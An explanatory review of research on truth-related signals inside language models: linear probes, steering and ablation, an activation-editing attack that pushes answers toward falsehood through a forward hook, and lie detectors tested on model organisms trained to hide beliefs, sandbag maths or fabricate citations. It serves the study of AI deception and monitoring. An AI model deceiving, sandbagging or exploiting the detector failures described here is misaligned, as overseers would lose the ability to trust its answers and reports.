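# Whether truth-related signals inside language models can be read, attacked and defended

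## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some of what it produces is false, often in the same confident tone as the rest. To make each prediction, the program computes many thousands of intermediate numbers. In the early 2020s, researchers began to search those numbers for patterns that differ between true and false statements, and several groups found them. Software could use a reliable pattern to flag a false sentence as the model produced it, or to correct the computation before the sentence appeared. An attacker could also tamper with the pattern.

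In *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models*, Yocam, Vaidyan and Wang (2026) built an attack that pushes a model's internal numbers towards the pattern typical of false answers, and a defence that pushes them back. To justify trying this, they briefly cite three earlier papers and conclude that "the representational basis for truthfulness exists and is structurally accessible". They describe their contribution as attacking and defending that basis.

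The three papers supply different kinds of evidence. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, asked models to judge proposed answers and compared the models' stated confidence with how often the answers were right. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a separate classifier to sort true sentences from false ones using only a model's internal numbers. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied how those numbers are arranged for true and false statements, then altered them to see whether the model's true-or-false answers changed. They studied only one model family, LLaMA-2, and list this among their limitations, although Yocam and colleagues credit them with a structure that is consistent across "model families".

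### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers; models with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) commonly have 32. Each layer does two things. An operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that in "The capital of Australia is" the list for the last word comes to carry information about Australia. A small neural network then transforms each token's list separately. Both operations add their results to the existing list:

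activation after a layer = activation before it + attention output + network output

An activation, or hidden state, is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. The residual stream is the running total that every layer takes as input and adds to. Because layers add to this total rather than overwrite it, a pattern that appears at layer 10 can still be present at layer 30, even if no layer in between used it.

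After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token. In the example, a good model gives "Canberra" a high probability and "Sydney" a lower one. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the process again. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that information in the model can affect the next word only if it reaches the final token's last-layer activation.

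### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations, separately from the model. They feed the model a set of statements labelled true or false, record the activation at a chosen layer, often at the last token, and fit a formula that predicts the label. For a linear probe the formula is

score = w · h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results. It never receives the text itself.

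An activation can also be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and w as a direction in that space. If true statements lie further along it than false ones, it is a truth direction. Subtracting the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones also gives a truth direction, with less computation. Both methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals. The success of probes across many models supports the weak form of the hypothesis, that some concepts correspond to directions. There are well-documented counterexamples to the strong form, that all concepts do.

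Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true item above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. The probes of Yocam and colleagues give higher scores to false answers, so their best AUROC of about 0.90 means that the false answer outranks the true one in roughly nine out of ten random pairs. AUROC measures only ranking, so a probe can have a high AUROC even if its scores are useless as probabilities.

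All of this is reading: recovering a truth-related signal from activations. Writing means changing the signal in order to change what the model says, and it has two main tools. Steering adds a chosen vector v to the activation while the model runs, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Ablation removes a direction. It subtracts from h whatever part of it lies along w:

h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w

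After that subtraction, a probe that uses w gives every statement the same score.

A probe's score can change without a change in the model's behaviour. The score is a weighted sum of the activation's values, so anyone who can edit the activation can move the score at will. The edit's effect on the model's answers depends on how the later layers respond, and the only way to find out is to look at the answers.

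### Confidence that a model states

Of the three papers, the one by Kadavath and colleagues deals least directly with activations. They worked with Anthropic models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. In their main procedure, a model first answers a question. They then show it the question with the proposed answer and ask whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A). The model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers with a P(True) of 70% are right, and likewise at other levels.

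The largest model was well calibrated on answer options that people had written, except near the extremes, where it was overconfident. It had more trouble judging its own answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated. Adding examples helped, and on short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its attempts at the same question helped too. Answers that scored above 50% were then far more likely to be right than answers in general. Accuracy and calibration fell sharply when the researchers replaced one multiple-choice option with "none of the above".

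This experiment can be run without examining the model's activations. The model computes P(True) from those activations, so something inside it must separate right answers from wrong ones when it is prompted to judge an answer. The experiment doesn't show where that something is, or whether the model makes the same distinction when it is simply writing.

Kadavath and colleagues also came closer to the model's internals by attaching an extra output and training it to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They derived the training target from thirty sampled answers per question. But they fine-tuned the whole model, not just the new output, so the training may have created part of the signal it exposed. P(IK) also predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly, not whether a statement is true. After training on trivia alone, the largest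 model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.606 on completing stories. Its probabilities were often badly calibrated on the new tasks.

Yocam and colleagues rely on this work again when they argue that their probes pick up "a genuine representational property rather than a surface artifact". It doesn't support that claim, because a model's stated confidence may be accurate while a probe trained on the same model picks up something superficial, such as the wording of the false answers.

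### Truthfulness, honesty and correctness

Suppose a quiz asks what share of their brains people use, and its answer key gives the popular misconception, ten per cent. A model trained on text that repeats this misconception answers "ten per cent". The answer is correct according to the key, but it is not truthful, because the claim is false. It may still be honest, because honesty means saying what the model itself represents as true, and nothing in this model marks the claim as false.

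Another model might give the same answer even though its activations represent the claim as false. That model is just as untruthful, and it is also dishonest. A probe might catch it, but no probe could detect the honest model's error, because the honest model's activations contain no trace of it.

Researchers define these distinctions differently. Kadavath and colleagues use honesty as a broad term for several properties, including truthfulness and calibration. Marks and Tegmark restrict truth to the factuality of plain statements. They set aside question answering and obedience to instructions, such as when a model told to answer wrongly replies that Paris is in Egypt. A probe trained on one of these distinctions may not work on another.

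### Four links in the argument

To get from the three papers to a working attack and defence, four things have to hold, and they can fail separately.

The signal has to be readable, meaning that some method must find a pattern in the model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, including statements it was not fitted on. Azaria and Mitchell tested this by holding out whole topics, and their classifier averaged between 71% and 83% accuracy, depending on the model.

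The method also has to read truth itself, not something correlated with it. Researchers can only train probes on settled facts, and Herrmann and Levinstein observe that settled facts are also verifiable online, believed by most Westerners and accepted by scientists. A probe that tracked any of these properties would do equally well on the training data. Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" using their own simple statements.

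The model also has to use the signal when it answers. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a person about to go out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was relying on the signal they changed. This test is more demanding than asking a model whether a statement is true or false, because the question doesn't mention truth.

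Finally, someone with access must be able to change the signal without damaging the model's other abilities. An edit that made a model wrong about geography but also ruined its grammar would show only that damaging a model changes its output. Barez and colleagues warn that steering may affect several features at once or work through unintended pathways, and that a direction found on one task may not work on another.

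The easiest distinction to overlook is between a signal that can be read and one that the model uses. In a toy model whose activations have only three numbers, an early layer could set the third to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, while every later layer gives that number a weight of zero. A probe on the third number would be right every time, but overwriting it would not change the model's output. Real models can also contain unused signals like this, so Barez and colleagues treat a successful probe as a source of hypotheses about what a model uses and ask for an intervention to test them.

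The same gap can arise because a model writes one word at a time. Azaria and Mitchell gave the March 2023 version of GPT-4 the opening "Pluto is the smallest", and it continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. Few accurate endings were possible after that opening. A model may well register the falsehood when it reaches the full stop, after it has already written the sentence.

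By these requirements, an attack needs more than a signal that "exists and is structurally accessible". Azaria and Mitchell give evidence that the signal can be read. Marks and Tegmark add evidence that the model uses it, though in a narrow setting where they measured how their edits changed the probabilities of the words "TRUE" and "FALSE" after a prompt that asked for one of them. Yocam and colleagues have to demonstrate selective change themselves, and they mostly report changes in probe scores. Their defence changed accuracy on multiple-choice questions by at most 0.01, from a starting point close to chance.

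### Who could make such changes

Steering and ablation require white-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines this as access to a system's inner workings, such as its weights, activations and gradients (which measure how a small change in one number would affect the result). With black-box access, a person can only send queries and observe the outputs.

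Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, has white-box access to that copy. They can record activations, train probes and prepare an edit on their own machine. Yocam and colleagues apply their edit through a forward hook, which is code that runs during the model's computation and alters the activations. This leaves the weights unchanged, so checking the model file would not reveal the edit.

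To use a prepared edit against a victim, however, the attacker must control the computation that produces the victim's answers. Yocam and colleagues name three situations where this is possible: a self-hosted service, a company that supplies fine-tuned models, and servers that an intruder has compromised. In any of these, the attacker could also rewrite the model's replies directly, without knowing anything about activations. Editing activations is therefore worthwhile only if it is harder to notice than a crude substitution or produces falsehoods that fit their context better.

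Yocam and colleagues exclude services that never expose hidden states, so this threat model does not cover a user who only types into a hosted chatbot. The user's prompt affects the activations, but the user cannot see them or choose a vector to add. The company that runs the chatbot can do both.

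## How the signal is read, and in which models

Researchers have read truth-related signals in dozens of language models, from under a billion parameters to at least a trillion. The results depend on how they build and test their probes and, as later studies found, on the model.

### From labelled statements to a tested probe

The choice of statements matters because a probe will use any regularity that predicts the label. If most false statements about cities ended in "China", a probe could score well by detecting that word. To prevent this, when Marks and Tegmark generated sentences such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", they drew the false countries with the same frequencies as the true ones. They also wrote Spanish–English translations and comparisons between numbers, and gave each set a negated or reversed counterpart.

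One more dataset contains no factual claims, only ordinary text that ends in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. A probe fitted on this set learns how probable a text is, which is easy to confuse with truth. For the plain city statements, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the sentence. For the negated ones the correlation was −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country.

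Researchers then choose which token to read. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the end of a statement can carry information about the whole of it. To find the right token, Marks and Tegmark took two prompts that differed in one city name, so that one ended in a true statement and the other in a false one. They copied single activations from the true run into the false run and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Activations over the statement's last word and its full stop had a large effect. They chose the full stop because activations over the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" formed one group whether or not they were true.

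The layer matters too. In the earliest layers, true and false statements are mixed together. They separate in the early-middle layers, and somewhat later for complicated sentences such as "It is the case both that A and that B". Azaria and Mitchell simply tried five layers in each of two 32-layer models, and got their best results at layer 20 in one and layer 16 in the other. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, calculated a ratio for every layer instead:

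separation = variance between the true and false groups / variance within the groups

They then used the layer with the highest ratio, which was layer 12 (counting from zero) in Llama 3.1 8B. In LLaMA-2-7B, the ratio had a clear peak only for Spanish translations. For other topics, the two groups barely separated at any layer.

A linear probe's accuracy on its training statements is no evidence of a signal when the probe has more weights than examples. Such a probe can almost always label every training statement correctly, even if the labels are random. An activation in these models contains thousands of numbers, each with its own weight in the probe, while Marks and Tegmark's set of negated translations contains 354 statements.

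The usual remedy is to hold some statements back for testing. A random fifth of the same dataset is an easy test, because the statements share a template and a topic with the rest. Statements on another topic or with another structure are a harder test. Azaria and Mitchell trained on five topics and tested on a sixth, and Marks and Tegmark tested each probe on every other dataset they had.

As a control, Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers, which erased everything the model had learned but left its architecture intact. They then fitted four kinds of probe to its activations for true and false statements about animals. On held-out statements, the probes' AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four with the original weights. A simple probe therefore can't produce this separation from the words alone, and depends on something the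 model learned in training.

### How a probe finds its direction

Logistic regression is the standard way to fit a linear probe. It turns the probe's score, w · h + b, into a probability that the statement is true:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The computer then adjusts w and b to make the following quantity as small as possible over n statements, where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one:

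L = −(1/n) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

Confident errors add the most to the sum. A true statement adds about 0.01 if the probe gives it a probability of 0.99, but about 4.6 if the probe gives it a probability of 0.01. Researchers usually add a penalty for large weights, because otherwise the weights grow without limit whenever some direction separates the two groups perfectly.

The difference of means needs no such search. If μ⁺ is the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones, then

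w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

and a natural cut-off lies halfway between the two averages, which gives b = −w · (μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2.

Take a toy model whose activations have only two numbers, and six statements:

- true: (2, 0), (4, 2), (6, 4)
- false: (0, 0), (2, 2), (4, 4)

The true statements average (4, 2) and the false ones (2, 2), so w = (2, 0). The midpoint between the averages is (3, 2), so b = −6 and the score of an activation (x, y) is 2x − 6. The true statements score −2, 2 and 6, and the false ones −6, −2 and 2. With a cut-off of zero, the probe classifies four of the six correctly. It misclassifies the true statement at (2, 0) and the false one at (4, 4). Its AUROC, with ties counted as half, is 7/9, or about 0.78.

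Logistic regression does better here. It finds a direction close to (1, −1), which amounts to computing x − y. That difference is 2 for every true statement and 0 for every false one, so it separates the two groups perfectly.

Yet the difference of means, (2, 0), better describes how the true activations differ from the false ones. Adding it to each false activation gives a true one: (0, 0) becomes (2, 0), (2, 2) becomes (4, 2), and (4, 4) becomes (6, 4). In this toy model, truth shifts an activation by (2, 0), and an unrelated feature, such as how familiar the topic is, spreads the statements along the diagonal. Logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel the unrelated feature. This improves the classification, but the tilted direction is no longer the one along which truth varies.

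Marks and Tegmark use this argument to defend the difference of means. When the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, they add a correction and compute the score as

(μ⁺ − μ⁻)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h

where Σ, the covariance matrix, describes how the numbers in an activation vary together within each group. They prove that if both groups follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, the corrected direction is the one logistic regression would find given unlimited data. The uncorrected direction remains available for other purposes, and it was usually the more effective one when they edited activations.

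Both methods need somebody to label the statements. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that does not. Contrast-consistent search starts from pairs of texts that cannot both be true, such as a question followed by "Yes" and the same question followed by "No". The researchers record an activation for each text. They then subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't succeed by recognising the answer word. For each pair, the probe computes two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the average of

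[ p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) ]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite claims. A probe that outputs 0.5 every time would meet this condition, so the second term penalizes that output. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01.

In Burns and colleagues' method, the loss is 0.01 whether the probe gives a statement and its negation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. The method can therefore find a direction without determining which end means "true", so researchers need a few labels or some other assumption to decide. Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, the probes were on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' direct answers.

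### Early results

Azaria and Mitchell tested Meta's OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-2-7B on true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. On unseen topics, their classifier averaged 71% accuracy with OPT and 83% with LLaMA-2. The classifier was a small neural network with several layers, not a linear probe. It could combine the numbers in an activation nonlinearly, so its success did not show that truth corresponds to a single direction.

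Marks and Tegmark looked for such a direction in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They first plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variation, without using any labels. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements within a single dataset formed visibly separate groups. In the 7B model, number comparisons grouped by surface features, such as whether the sentence contained the word "eighty". The 13B model separated true comparisons from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences. In the 70B model, the direction was the same for both.

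Transfer between datasets also improved with model size. In the two larger models, probes fitted only on both kinds of number comparison classified Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy, with all three fitting methods. This is much stronger evidence than a test on held-back comparisons, because the two topics have almost nothing in common. Transfer was generally better when the training data included both statements and their opposites. Difference-of-means probes did worse than the others in the 7B model and about equally well in the larger two.

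Probes fitted on the set of probable and improbable texts were used to check whether the truth signal was only the probability of the text. They were accurate on Spanish translations, where true sentences are also probable, but did worse than guessing on datasets where true sentences tend to be improbable. The LLaMA-2 models therefore represent something relevant to truth beyond the probability of the text.

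### Does every model have a truth direction?

Earlier critics had found that truth probes often fail on statements containing "not", and had attributed this to the probes. Bao and colleagues suspected that the cause lay in the models. For each of six topics, they fitted probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated versions of the same facts. If a model represents truth consistently, the same direction should separate true statements from false ones in both sets.

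They tried four kinds of probe on eight Llama models, counting a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5. The probes failed on all six topics in LLaMA-2-7B and its chat version. They succeeded on four topics in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-2-13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five in Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. The choice of probe made little difference in the more capable models, which supports the view that the earlier failures were due largely to the models rather than the probes.

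However, the bar for success was low enough that a probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would pass, and a probe that weak has little practical use. The eight models all come from one developer. They also differ in training data and generation as well as size, so the comparison can't isolate what makes the direction consistent. Llama 3.1 8B matched the larger but older LLaMA-2-13B, which suggests that parameter count alone does not determine consistency.

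*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) covers far more models, 63 from 16 families, but its main measurement compares published benchmark scores instead of reading activations. The benchmarks are HellaSwag, which tests common-sense reasoning, and TruthfulQA, which asks questions built around popular misconceptions. Across eight Pythia models, higher HellaSwag scores went with lower TruthfulQA scores almost without exception (a correlation of −0.989). In larger models from several families, the two scores rose together. The relationship changed at sizes ranging from about 0.12 billion parameters in OPT to 7 billion in Falcon. The Phi and Qwen3 families showed no such change at any size tested, which Amin attributes to their carefully selected training data.

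These scores describe a model's answers, which could become less truthful while its activations still separated true statements from false ones as well as before. Amin did examine hidden states in 40 models, but by comparing the average activation for reasoning prompts with the average for truthfulness prompts. Those averages can be similar whether or not a probe could separate true statements from false ones. At most, the results give reason to expect that any model-size threshold for reading the signal will differ between model families.

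### Four lie detectors on 31 models

A more direct comparison came in June 2026 from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested lie detectors on 31 open-weight models from nine developers. It defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. Unlike in the earlier studies, a probe must therefore predict whether the model's own reply contradicts what the model represents as true.

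To produce lies, the researchers asked trivia questions under 128 instructions, half of which encouraged honesty and half of which encouraged lying, for instance through pressure or role-play. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral instruction. Half the lying instructions also told the model to stick to its story if challenged. The test set had about 5,000 replies. They chose layers and other settings on a separate set of 3,000, with different questions and instructions, so this tuning couldn't inflate the results.

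Two of the detectors read activations. The Apollo probe follows a 2025 design from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Its training data pair factual statements with instructions to be honest or deceptive, and it averages its score over all the tokens of a reply. The new Did-You-Lie probe reads the activation at the token where the model answers yes or no to a follow-up question, "did you lie in the last message?" Its training examples include lies followed by either answer, so the answer alone does not determine the label.

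The unrelated-questions classifier uses output probabilities. After a reply, the researchers ask the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and record how strongly its probabilities favour "yes" for each. Past work had found that these probabilities shift after a lie. The remaining detector uses only text. Another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the conversation and the chain of thought (the reasoning that a model writes before its reply) and rates how likely a lie is.

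Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. Guessing gives 0.5. They compared this accuracy with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many capability benchmarks. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71, where 1 would mean that accuracy and capability rank the models in the same order.

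The trend has many exceptions. Kimi K2.6 had the highest capability score, but the Apollo probe reached only 0.84 on it and the Did-You-Lie probe 0.73. On GLM-4.7, which scored twelve points lower on the capability index, they reached 0.95 and 0.93. The trend within a single family can also depend on the probe. Across four Gemma 4 models, from the smallest to the largest, the Apollo probe rose from 0.79 to 0.95, while the Did-You-Lie probe began at 0.76 and ended at 0.68.

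In some cases, a model's capability predicted how well a probe worked better than its size did. Llama 3.3 70B has over seventeen times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-4B but scores 14 on the capability index, against 27 for Qwen. The Apollo probe did slightly better on Qwen, with 0.89 against 0.84 on Llama.

### Models trained to hide something

In those tests, an instruction in the prompt told the model to lie, so a probe might have detected only the effect of that instruction. Safety researchers worry most about lies that would come from training, with nothing in the prompt to reveal them. To study such lies, researchers build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way.

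A model organism that has learned to give a false answer may no longer represent the answer as false, or it may have learned to produce the answer without any belief about it. In either case, the answer would not count as a lie. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of existing open-weight model organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

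The researchers therefore built 13 new models from two versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Some held a belief about the user's gender and denied it when asked. Others deliberately made mistakes in maths questions asked in English, or fabricated citations when the topic was AI safety. To create these models, the researchers wrote a prompt describing the hidden behaviour, collected the base model's replies to about 2,000 questions under that prompt, and had another model tidy them up. They then trained the base model on the replies without the prompt.

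They tested only on conversations in which the chain of thought clearly stated the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief had effects in unfamiliar situations. In one test, the model had to translate into French a sentence about a trip to the bakery, where the grammar depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. In tests of this kind, the organisms built on the newer Qwen model used the gender they had been taught in 78% of cases, and those built on the older one in 60%. On 94% of new problems, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

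On these models, the detectors that had worked on prompted lies did much worse. The figures are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

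The two measures differ because balanced accuracy depends on a cut-off. Cooney and colleagues set each cut-off so that the detector would flag 1% of ordinary replies. On the model organisms, the Apollo probe still picked up some signal, ranking a random lie above a random honest reply about three times in four, but its preset cut-off was almost useless.

The language model that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, the best result. It had an advantage because the researchers had selected conversations in which the chain of thought revealed the belief.

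A follow-up experiment helps explain the drop. The researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret through a prompt, with no extra training. The Apollo probe still performed at chance, so it couldn't detect this kind of lie whether the secret came from training or a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training, rather than the type of lie, caused its decline.

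Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. They reran the original Apollo experiment and found an apparent error in how its code set the cut-off. Correcting it lowered the share of lies caught in one dataset from 96% to 73%.

### Larger probes and more data

Four months later, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results on some of the same model organisms. The team, at the research organisation FAR.AI, assembled 163,016 conversations. Half of them contain a statement that the model should know is false, usually because it contradicts something earlier in the conversation. The team compared a linear probe and a small neural network with two larger probes that combine information from many tokens and six layers, one of which is a small transformer.

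The tests covered nine models from the Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Kimi families. On the main test, spotting concealed sabotage, every probe did far worse on the smallest Qwen and Nemotron models than on the larger ones. Among the larger models, the choice of probe mattered little except on Kimi K3, where the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.89 and both larger probes reached 0.98.

The same pattern appeared when they probed Chinese models' replies on politically sensitive subjects, where the models sometimes repeat official falsehoods. All four probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. In another test, a hint in the prompt led the model to change an answer it had given ten times out of ten without the hint. The transformer probe was close to perfect on Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, and weakest on the two models that use the fewest parameters per token.

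Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight model organisms, seven of them from the UK study. The transformer probe had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight. It reached 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a gender secret, but only 0.63 on the one that underperforms in maths. They argue that this model may not represent itself as having a hidden goal when asked about it without prior context. After they added an example of its sabotage to the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

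These figures show that trained lies can be detected more accurately than in the June results. But the two teams used different training data, probes and scoring methods, so we can't tell which change made the difference. The researchers also tried a simpler measure. They asked each organism "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities of an answer that admits the lie and one that denies it. This had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight organisms, against 0.908 for the transformer probe, so on these models a large probe detected little that couldn't already be detected from the output probabilities.

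### Coverage so far

These studies cover most of the well-known open-weight model families. Some tested whether a probe can distinguish true statements from false ones, and others tested whether one can detect a model's own lies.

| Family | Models tested | What the probes had to detect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 6.7B | False statements | Azaria and Mitchell |
| Llama | LLaMA-2 7B to 70B; Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | False statements | Azaria and Mitchell; Marks and Tegmark; Bao and colleagues |
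| Llama | Llama 3.3 70B | Lies | Cooney and colleagues |
| Qwen | 2B to 397B | Lies | Cooney and colleagues; Hollinsworth and colleagues |
| Gemma | 2B to 31B | Lies | Cooney and colleagues |
| gpt-oss | 20B and 120B | Lies | Cooney and colleagues |
| Kimi | K2.5, K2.6 and K3 | Lies | Cooney and colleagues; Hollinsworth and colleagues |
| Nemotron-3 | Nano, Super and Ultra | Lies | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
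| DeepSeek, GLM, MiniMax, MiMo | DeepSeek-V3.2; GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.1; MiniMax-M2 and M2.7; MiMo-V2-Flash | Lies | Cooney and colleagues |

In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) reads truth directions in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and adds OLMo, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI.

Very little of this work covers closed frontier models, because outsiders cannot record their activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues could use Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol only to read text, through the developers' online services. Anthropic's early research on P(IK) used the internals of its own models, but those models date from 2022. Cooney and colleagues cite a more recent result, the 2025 finding by Wang and colleagues that Apollo-type probes performed poorly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A result on a single model can't show whether the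 probes performed poorly because of the model's capability or because of some peculiarity of its training.

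## What a truth probe measures

A probe's high accuracy on held-out statements shows that something in the model's activations separates the true statements from the false ones, but not what that something is. The settled facts in the training data are true, widely believed and easy to verify, so testing on more of them can't show which of these properties the probe detects. Only testing on statements that have some of these properties but not others can show that.

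### Properties that coincide with truth

Researchers can test only claims whose truth or falsehood is settled. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this excludes claims such as "humans have free will" and "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", even though people would like to know what a model represents about them.

Among the settled facts that remain, truth often coincides with likely wording, so a truth probe may be detecting likelihood instead. Marks and Tegmark showed that the probability of the text could not fully explain their results on LLaMA-2, but later work has raised the concern again. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested three methods of reading truth in four model families, using statements that were progressively less like the models' training text. It concludes that the truth signal relies on superficial resemblance to that text. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe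 What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes "may track coherence or likelihood", although they worked well on other datasets.

It is harder to rule out that a probe measures whether a claim is commonly believed rather than whether it is true. Researchers could test the probe on popular misconceptions, but this would distinguish the two only where the model has learned that the misconception is false, and they would first need another way to establish that.

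The prompt suggests two more possible explanations for a probe's results. In ordinary question answering, the true answer is also the one the task calls for, so a probe may detect whether an answer complies with the task rather than whether it is true. The text before a statement also usually agrees with the facts, so a probe may detect whether the statement agrees with that text.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three datasets that reverse these correlations. In the first, the prompt contains questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model comes to find a false answer more probable than a true one. In the second, the system prompt describes a character who privately holds a false belief, such as Nora, who believes that 7 × 6 = 13. The prompt doesn't tell the model to voice the belief. The third asks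 questions such as "What is 7+6?" and requests an answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong one, "[11]", follows it.

The researchers ran these tests on eight linear probes from earlier work, which differ mainly in their training data. Every probe failed at least one test. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts combined with answers that conflict with an instruction, passed all three. This suggests that better training data can remove some of the confusion, although the same team designed both the probe and the tests. None of the three tests distinguishes truth from common belief.

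### Perfect aliasing

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) examines an extreme case in which truth and a competing property agree on every training example. A system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1." The user claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, and each prompt sets anew which letter means 0 and which means 1, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

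Every trial has a true bit t and a prescribed answer a:

- with an ally, a = t
- with a rival, a = 1 − t

Suppose a researcher has no labelled examples of deception and trains a truth probe only on ally trials, where the true answer is always the prescribed answer. A probe trained on the same trials to identify the prescribed answer would use the same activations and labels, so it would have the same weights. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels perfect aliasing. Neither the training data nor tests on more ally trials can show whether the resulting score represents the truth or the prescribed answer.

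On rival trials, the two interpretations predict opposite rankings. Draw one rival trial whose secret bit is 1 and another whose secret bit is 0, and call the probe's scores s₁ and s₀. As a truth detector, the probe should give the first trial the higher score:

AUROC for truth = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

The prescribed answers are the other way round, so a detector of the prescribed answer should give the second trial the higher score:

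AUROC for prescribed answer = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

Either s₁ is larger, s₀ is larger, or they are equal. The probabilities of these three cases add up to 1, and so do the two AUROCs.

For example, suppose the probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.6 to two rival trials with a secret bit of 1, and scores of 0.5 and 0.9 to two with a secret bit of 0. There are four ways to pair a 1 trial with a 0 trial, and the probe ranks the 1 trial higher in only one of them (0.6 against 0.5). Its AUROC is therefore 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

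Reversing the sign of a probe's scores turns an AUROC of x into 1 − x. This holds for any score, including random numbers, but it changes how to interpret a very low AUROC. If a truth probe has an AUROC of 0.01 on a model that deceives, it ranks the trials almost perfectly in reverse, so the information is still there. A score far below 0.5 therefore doesn't show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

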